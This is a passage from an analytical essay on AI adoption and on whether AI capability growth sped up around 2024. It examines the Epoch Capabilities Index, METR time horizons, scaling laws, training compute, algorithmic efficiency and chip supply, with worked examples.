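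The opposing argument is that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can do the work of adoption themselves. An agent could write the code that connects a chatbot to a bank's records, or operate old software through its existing screens so that no connection is needed. Earlier technologies couldn't do this work, so people had to redesign factories around electric motors, for example.

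Some recent evidence supports this view. A third of McKinsey's respondents had replaced a software purchase with something built in-house, a job that previously required a team of programmers. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share extending their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Lichtenberg reports that AI use among American businesses was 2.3 percentage points higher in late 2026 than firms had predicted six months earlier. Allen reports that in mid-2025 it had only matched their predictions.

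Firms have been less accurate in predicting the consequences of AI. The share of McKinsey's respondents who reported that AI had reduced their workforce over the past year was about half the share who had predicted this in the previous survey. Firms are adopting AI faster than they expected but changing less than expected, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

Fixed costs weigh most heavily on smaller firms, which makes these firms a sharper test of whether agents are lowering those costs. An agent that cut the small bank's setup cost from $200,000 to $20,000 would shorten its break-even time from more than four years to under six months. If such savings were already common, smaller organisations should be catching up with large ones. In McKinsey's surveys, however, the share of organisations with less than $1 billion in revenue that were extending their use of agents stayed at 22%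 while the large ones pulled ahead. Agents may yet remove the old obstacles, but by mid-2026 they had mostly helped the organisations that could already best afford to overcome them.

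## Testing whether AI capability growth has sped up

Whether agents can overcome the obstacles to adoption depends partly on how fast the underlying models improve. Two measures cover enough models and years to test whether that improvement has sped up: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon expresses capability as the length of task a model can complete. On both measures, frontier capability has risen faster since 2024 than before. It is less certain that growth is still speeding up, or that the speedup extends to work a computer can't check.

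### How the ECI turns benchmarks into one score

A benchmark is useful for only a few years. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, and at either extreme it can't separate a good model from a better one. Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. The ECI applies the same idea to models. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

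σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. For a model with an ECI of 155, a(θ − b) is 0.2 × 5 = 1. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the model should score 73%. A model at 160 should score 88%, and one at 130 should score 2%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same steepness, the model at 155 should score 27%.

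A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the recorded scores. If several models score 88% on one benchmark and 50% on another, and both benchmarks have a steepness of 0.2, the second must be ten points harder. Because some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

The scale needs fixed points because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, an index score means nothing on its own, but a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A steeper trend would then indicate faster progress.

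### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out a method with a more familiar unit. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For the rest, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the task's length. The curve can be written as

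P(success) = σ(β(log₂H − log₂t))

where t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is two hours and β is 0.7. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(−1.4), or 20%. A half-hour task is two doublings shorter, which gives 80%. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of about half an hour.

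Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

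How long a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this is because models have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single step.

The time horizon has grown exponentially while the ECI has risen along straight lines, and these two patterns are compatible. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. Acceleration would mean that the doubling time is getting shorter, so exponential growth in the time horizon is not evidence of acceleration.

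### A break in April 2024

For its first test, Epoch AI estimated scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It then compared how well those 17 scores fit a single straight line and two straight segments joined at a break. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. In the fitted line, top scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

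A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the lines using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that add a penalty for each extra number and for which lower values are better. The bent line lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. When Epoch AI repeatedly drew new samples from the 17 points, the bent line had the lower AIC in about 90% of samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

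That is decent evidence for so few points, but it probably overstates the case a little. Among 5,000 candidate dates, some will make a bend look useful even if the points are scattered randomly around a straight line, and the usual penalties don't fully account for searching through so many dates. Scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain.

The size of the change is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it, a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. At first sight, this counts against the idea that those models caused the change.

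But the two segments had to meet, so the bent line couldn't represent a sudden jump. If the frontier jumped in September and then rose more steeply, the best-fitting bend would come before September, so that the line could reach the higher level in time. Epoch AI's later trend lines suggest how much earlier. On 12 September 2024, its line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models and rising 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backward, the lines cross about 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A break in April 2024 is therefore compatible with a jump in September.

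### Testing curves on later data

The first test didn't include a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper. Epoch AI addressed this in April 2026 by fitting eight kinds of trend to four measures of capability. Three were a single straight line, a bent line, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five could get steeper over time. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a specific date.

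A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, which tests each curve on data left out of the fit. Suppose the frontier score is 120, 126, 132, 146 and 160 in five successive years. A straight line fitted to the first four scores predicts 152 for the fifth year, while a quadratic curve predicts 162. The quadratic is off by two points and the line by eight, so the quadratic predicts better in this case. Epoch AI first fitted every curve to a short early period and measured the errors over the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main criterion was the error over the next six months.

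The two separate lines did best on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and also followed a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. The result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, including one designed to stop more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

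This is stronger evidence than the first test because it measured how well the curves predicted. However, Epoch AI chose the candidate curves in 2026, when it was already known that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have thought to draw a separate line for those models. Several steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The study makes a constant pace since 2023 unlikely on these three measures, but it can't firmly establish what kind of acceleration occurred.

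The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no speed-up, since a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real speed-up.

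The three measures that sped up are also not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply in these fields because a computer can check the answers. A similar result on one measure of a different kind of work, such as legal advice, would be stronger evidence about AI in general than these three results together.

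### Steady growth since the break

With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record for their type, and another to the ten non-reasoning models that had done the same. As mentioned earlier, the reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line 6. The non-reasoning line ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, because Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model.

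A straight line after the break suggests that the slope changed once, because compounding acceleration would have kept making the line steeper after September 2024. We can check this roughly by splitting the period after the break at GPT-5's release and comparing the slopes of the two parts.

| Period | Rise in the ECI frontier | Length | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 to 150.0 | 0.90 years | 14.8 |
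| GPT-5 (August 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 0.84 years | 14.9 |

The two rates are almost identical, but a three-point error in Claude Fable 5's score would change the second rate by more than three points a year, so growth could still have sped up modestly. (The score used here is slightly higher than the 161 in an earlier version of the index.)

Short periods are especially misleading. If we start the second period with GPT-5 Pro, which came out in October 2025 and scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, the rate becomes 18 points a year, and progress would seem to have sped up again. Someone who looked only at the summer of 2026 might conclude that progress had stopped, because no model released between 9 June and 13 August beat Claude Fable 5. By then the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above the record, which is well within the normal scatter around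 the line.

The difference between steady and compounding growth becomes very large over a few years. At 14 points a year, the frontier would reach about 190 in June 2028. If the yearly rise grew by a third each year, it would reach about 206. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, the extra 16 points would make it roughly nine times as long.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the ECI's public data can't rule out a further acceleration inside one company, and METR's study of Anthropic found that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled since October 2025.

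### METR's shorter doubling times

METR's 2025 paper reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also suggested that the pace might have quickened in 2024, but based this on only six models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR's January 2026 update, the estimated doubling time since 2024 was about four months. METR's November 2026 figure was 3.6 months.

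The seven-month figure from March 2025 averages over more than five years, most of them before reasoning models, while the four-month figure from January 2026 covers only recent years. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that the doubling time fell between those two dates. Together they suggest one speed-up around 2024, much like the ECI. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, compared with eightfold for a doubling time of four months and tenfold for 3.6 months. The difference between eightfold and tenfold is small compared with the uncertainty in the data.

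METR's figures, as Epoch AI reproduces them, show that uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes in November 2025. That is almost four doublings in 17 months, or one every 4.3 months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so the doubling time would be 6.8 months at the lower end and 2.8 at the upper end. A trend fitted to many models is more precise than this comparison of two, but the newest models strongly influence it and are the hardest to measure.

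Time horizons are hard to measure for the most capable models because there are few long tasks to test them on. METR (2026) changed its task suite in January but still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, so 12 hours in February was far ahead of that forecast, although she did not take the exact number literally.

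By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with the existing trend. A model that passes almost every available test could be slightly or much better than its predecessor, so results from mid-2026 can't show whether the doubling time was still shrinking.

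Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every task took people half as long as METR believed, every model's horizon would halve, but the time between doublings would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included several sources of error in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

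One important exception would arise if METR tended to give the hardest tasks to its best people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Recent horizons would then be too low, and growth since 2024 would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR extended its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are advancing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still improving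 exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Similar weaknesses had appeared in June, when Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

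Models are improving at this work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few earlier ratings to show whether this progress has sped up, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. In internal tests, OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal results with the horizons implied by ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

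A shorter horizon alone does not mean slower growth, because METR has found similar exponential trends at very different horizon lengths in several other fields. More tellingly, Naam observes that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a very short record, and employees may have given AI harder tasks as they learned to trust it. Still, this is some of the only direct evidence of how fast AI is improving at real work, and it does not support a general acceleration.

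A model with a record ECI score can also fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two had the highest ECI scores of any model. A single round of tests can't show how fast models are improving at this work.

### Does capability have a natural unit?

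A claim that AI capability growth has sped up assumes that the steps on the capability scale are equal. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has shown that one more point on a capability index is always the same amount of improvement.

Suppose a frontier rises from 126 to 132 in one year and to 146 in the next. On another scale that ranks every model in the same order, both gains might be six points, so there would be no acceleration.

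Epoch AI's partial answer is that a fixed number of ECI points always multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by the same factor. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.2, a five-point gain multiplies this ratio by about 2.7, whether the model starts from 10% or 80% correct. The scale is therefore not arbitrary, because a compressed version would need a more complicated formula to fit the scores. But equal gains in points aren't necessarily equally hard to achieve or equally valuable to users. The ECI's trend break is best understood as a change in how fast models' odds of answering benchmark questions correctly improve.

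Hours of human work, though seemingly a natural unit, have a similar problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about two and 30 minutes, task length made almost no difference to difficulty for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

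The easy stretch should have made progress look faster before the speed-up, because the frontier crossed it too early to create a false acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, and the frontier reached 30 minutes in late 2024. A more recent crossing could have created a false acceleration. With this timing, Fithian's correction if anything makes the later growth more impressive.

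### Could the growth follow an S-curve?

Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve that later flattens towards a ceiling, as adoption does in Fisher and Pry's model. If AI capability follows such a curve, the speed-up since 2024 could be real and still end soon.

Early data provide very little information about where the ceiling is. Suppose three time horizons start at one hour and initially double about every four months. One keeps growing exponentially, and the others follow S-curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 100 hours.

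| Time since start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 339 hours | 84 hours |

After a year, the three values differ by half an hour, too little to detect when the interval for a single model runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even after two years, all three would fit within that interval. METR gives this as a reason not to fit an S-curve, since tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings while growth shows no sign of slowing. The argument is sound, but it also means the data can't show that there is no ceiling.

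S-curve forecasts are easier to test if they predict that growth should already have flattened. A standard S-curve is halfway to its ceiling when its growth begins to slow. If the time horizon had reached that point with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, at 4.8 hours, it could never exceed 9.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours less than three months later. The uncertainty interval for that estimate starts at 5.3 hours, so the result alone doesn't rule out the 9.6-hour ceiling, but later models make an early ceiling very hard to defend. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 completed tasks that no public model tested by METR had completed. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check.

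The ECI gives a similar result. It rose just as fast after GPT-5 as before it, at least until June 2026. It should have been flattening if horizons were approaching a ceiling and five points still corresponded to roughly one doubling in horizon. Epoch AI's trend line puts the frontier at about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175 for a new record. A run of new records well below that interval would be the first good sign of a slowdown.

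Individual benchmarks can't provide that sign, because their scores follow an S-curve even when capability grows steadily. If the frontier started at 136 and rose by 14 points a year, the best score on the earlier benchmark, with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, would go from 6% to 50% in the first year and to 94% in the second. In the third year it would gain only about five percentage points, although the models would have improved as much as in each of the first two years.

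## Computing power and training efficiency as causes

Developers make AI models more capable by training them with more computing power and by using that power more efficiently. Computing power and efficiency have both grown quickly for years, so they explain steady progress well but are a weaker explanation for the change of pace in 2024.

### From computation to capability

A language model's loss measures how far off its predictions of the next token are. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and summarised the results in a scaling law:

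L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss of an infinitely large model with unlimited data, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and B set how much extra loss comes from a limited model and limited data, and α and β set how quickly it shrinks as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

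Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a model ten times as large trained on ten times as much text needs a hundred times the computation.

| Model size (N) | Training tokens (D) | Relative computation | Loss | Gap above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
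| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 10,000 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing power roughly halves the remaining gap. The first increase lowers the loss by about 0.25, while the last lowers it by only 0.06 and takes 10,000 times as much computing power.

A small fall in loss can still greatly improve a model's capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose makers kept the training methods nearly constant. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If that ratio holds, exponential growth in computation produces exponential growth in the time horizon. But the evidence is limited, because it covers only two families and many of the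 horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The gains also seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models.

### Effective compute

Better methods and data let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training computation by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with five times as much computation as last year's, using methods that need a third as much for the same result. Its effective compute has grown 15-fold. After a second year of the same growth, the total increase would be 225-fold, compared with 25-fold if efficiency had not improved in either year.

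Computing power grows through higher spending and better chips. Thompson's *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* estimates that investment grows 3.6-fold a year, while hardware improves 1.4-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold. Together, these increase effective compute 14-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, investment accounts for almost half of that growth, algorithms for about two-fifths and hardware for the rest. Growth in effective compute therefore depends heavily on how long companies can keep multiplying their spending.

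### How fast computation is growing

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth in computation, close to the direct estimate.

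The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second. By January 2026, companies had bought more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the total stock was still tripling every year in mid-2026, but the stock can't keep growing faster than sales for long.

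Neither series sped up in 2024. Training computation kept growing at about the same rate while the yearly rise in the ECI frontier more than doubled, so extra training computation is unlikely to be the main cause of the faster rise. But developers often don't disclose how much computation they use, especially for reinforcement learning, so a shift of computation into post-training could be hard to see in these totals.

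### Where the efficiency gains come from

Efficiency could have sped up instead, but it is much harder to measure. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of past models that the computation needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. They assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI accepts in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting this assumption could change the result by nearly a factor of ten.

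Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer that nearly all language models now use, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains overstates progress, since it predicts a 21.7-fold gain.

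Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues increased computation. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating the trend to the computation used for a 2023 model gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better division of computation between model size and data, following Hoffmann and colleagues, accounted for a further factor of 3.7. Together, these changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

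Training efficiency can seem to improve even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a new design has a tenfold advantage over an old one, and the advantage doubles whenever training computation grows tenfold. After computation has grown a thousandfold, the advantage is 80-fold. An analyst who compares each year's models with the old design will report steady progress in algorithms, but the increase from tenfold to 80-fold came entirely from training the same design with more computation.

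The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations and the 2023 model, Epoch AI notes, used about 100,000 times that. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in training data, which may be the larger factor. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. Better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better methods 3.7-fold. These models were small too, and large models may depend less on carefully selected text. Many improvements in methods also never show up as efficiency gains, because their main benefit is to keep very large training runs from failing.

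| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public data and methods, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected methods, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training, inferred from time horizons | 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | About 10-fold |

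The two highest estimates are the only ones that include post-training, and they are the least certain. Epoch AI's 80% range runs from twofold to 50-fold. None of the five estimates shows whether efficiency began to grow faster in 2024. But Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over a recent year with little growth in training computation, and suspects that better data was the reason. Efficiency therefore remains a possible cause of the speed-up, while the amount of computation seems an unlikely one.

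### What a slowdown in computation would do

Even if computation didn't cause the speed-up, progress may still depend on it. Whitfill and colleagues argue that researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also need computation, and that new ideas get harder to find. In their model, efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the growth of computation. If computation for experiments and training grows at the same rate g, then

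growth rate of the time horizon = γ(1 + r)g

Here γ is the sensitivity of the time horizon to effective compute, about 0.45, and r is the growth in efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental computation. Since γ and r are constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of four months would become eight months. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fivefold annual growth is about 2.2-fold (the square root of five).

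The formula gives a rough idea of what would happen if training computation grew only as fast as chip sales, by 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. The logarithmic growth rate would be 57% as high, so a four-month doubling time would lengthen to seven months. That was METR's estimate for the years since 2019, so the slowdown would cancel the whole speed-up since 2024.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation, under which growth slows from about 2028. The model projects a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

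Those dates assume a seven-month doubling time, but METR's recent results suggest a much shorter one. A horizon that started at 16 hours in May 2026 and doubled every four months would reach a working month, about 167 hours, by mid-2027, before the projected slowdown starts. The faster doubling also weakens the central claim that horizons grow in proportion to computation, because horizon growth sped up when growth in training computation did not. The model is more useful for showing how a shortage would slow progress than for predicting when a milestone will arrive.

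The model also assumes that computation, not researchers' time, limits the discovery of better methods. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving the growth of computation would then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI could do the research with few experiments, the model would no longer apply.

### Steady growth and one-off jumps

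Capability rises by a similar amount each time computation multiplies by the same factor. Fivefold annual growth in computation therefore produces a steady rise in capability, and a faster rise would require computation to grow by a larger factor each year.

A single model can still jump ahead. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every six months, each trained with 2.2 times as much computation as the last, or about five times as much each year. For one release, it borrows chips from other projects and uses 11 times as much computation as for the previous model. This increase equals three normal steps, so the model arrives a year early. To repeat the jump six months later, the laboratory would need another 11-fold increase, but its supply of chips has grown only 2.2-fold. If it returns the borrowed chips, its regular training runs will take a year to catch up with the large one.

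Progress would appear to accelerate sharply just after such a release and might appear to plateau over the following year, but the long-run trend would be the same as before. If the laboratory permanently gave training a larger share of its chips, the result would be a level shift. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests an unusually large training run as one explanation for the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026.

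### Limits on further growth

If revenue falls behind, it will be the first limit on the growth of spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and this was growing fourfold annually. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $640 billion a year. Wiblin puts the whole industry's investment in AI data centres at about $600 billion in 2026 and estimates that the data centres will need to earn roughly that much every year to repay investors. In July, he expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annualised revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Revenue on that scale makes the present spending easier to defend, but spending can't keep growing fourfold for long unless revenue keeps multiplying too.

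The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Newer chips, which do more computation with the same power, probably account for most of the difference.

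Chips may be the tightest limit. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that can print the most advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. Leading laboratories can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI could in principle quadruple its share, but the five as a group could do little more than double theirs.

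Developers have also lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier training runs to reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training computation would then grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

Under the scaling law, a shortage of data would limit how far larger models could reduce the loss. If D stayed at 14 trillion tokens, the data term would stay at 0.086 however large the model became, so the loss could not fall below 1.776. The last row of the earlier table, with ten times the data, reaches 1.752. Developers can add to the supply by generating synthetic text with AI, but the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment did not test how well that works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages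 of data would slow rapid AI progress without stopping it.

Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030. That seems likely for the next year or so, since the spending is already under way. It is more doubtful after that, because longer training runs should stop helping around 2027, OpenAI's projected growth slows from about 2028, and laboratories cannot keep increasing their share of the world's chips indefinitely.

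### How long AI chips stay useful

New AI chips displace older ones quickly, at least in sales. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of Nvidia's shipments show the H100 replacing the A100 between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023, and the Blackwell generation replacing the H100 between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025. Each takeover in unit sales took about a year. Two cases can't establish a trend, but they show no acceleration. The speed also partly reflects Nvidia's production plans, since Nvidia decides which chips to make.

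Chips stay in use much longer than they stay on sale. Epoch AI found that about four years after a generation of Nvidia chips is introduced, its share of all the computing power Nvidia has sold typically falls below half. Even then, the older chips may all still be running, because their share falls whenever companies buy newer ones.

The useful life of AI chips is disputed. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry criticised technology companies for spreading the cost of chips over a longer period than Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years. Many companies assume that chips will last about six years. The choice greatly affects reported profits, since $60 billion of chips costs $20 billion a year over three years but $10 billion over six.

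An old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total power draw at roughly twice that of its chips. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs about 11 cents an hour, while Todd gives a rental price of around $2 an hour. If that price fell by 30% a year, as prices for computing power usually have, it would take about eight years to reach the cost of electricity. The costs of staff, repairs and buildings would shorten that period, but probably not to three years.

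The case for replacing chips early is stronger where power is scarce. A Blackwell B200 does 2.5 times as much computation as an H100 and draws 1.7 times as much power. A full data centre with no spare electricity could therefore get almost 50% more computation by replacing its H100s with B200s, although each B200 costs about $37,000.

Rental prices for chips rose in early 2026, whereas a short useful life would predict a fall. Todd reports that the price of computing power rose 30% in four months, and by July, according to Wiblin, renting an H100 cost 50% more than in December and slightly more than two years earlier. By then, Blackwell had almost entirely replaced the H100 in sales. Prices probably rose because demand for AI agents grew faster than the supply of chips, so customers rented whatever was available, which kept the older H100 in service.

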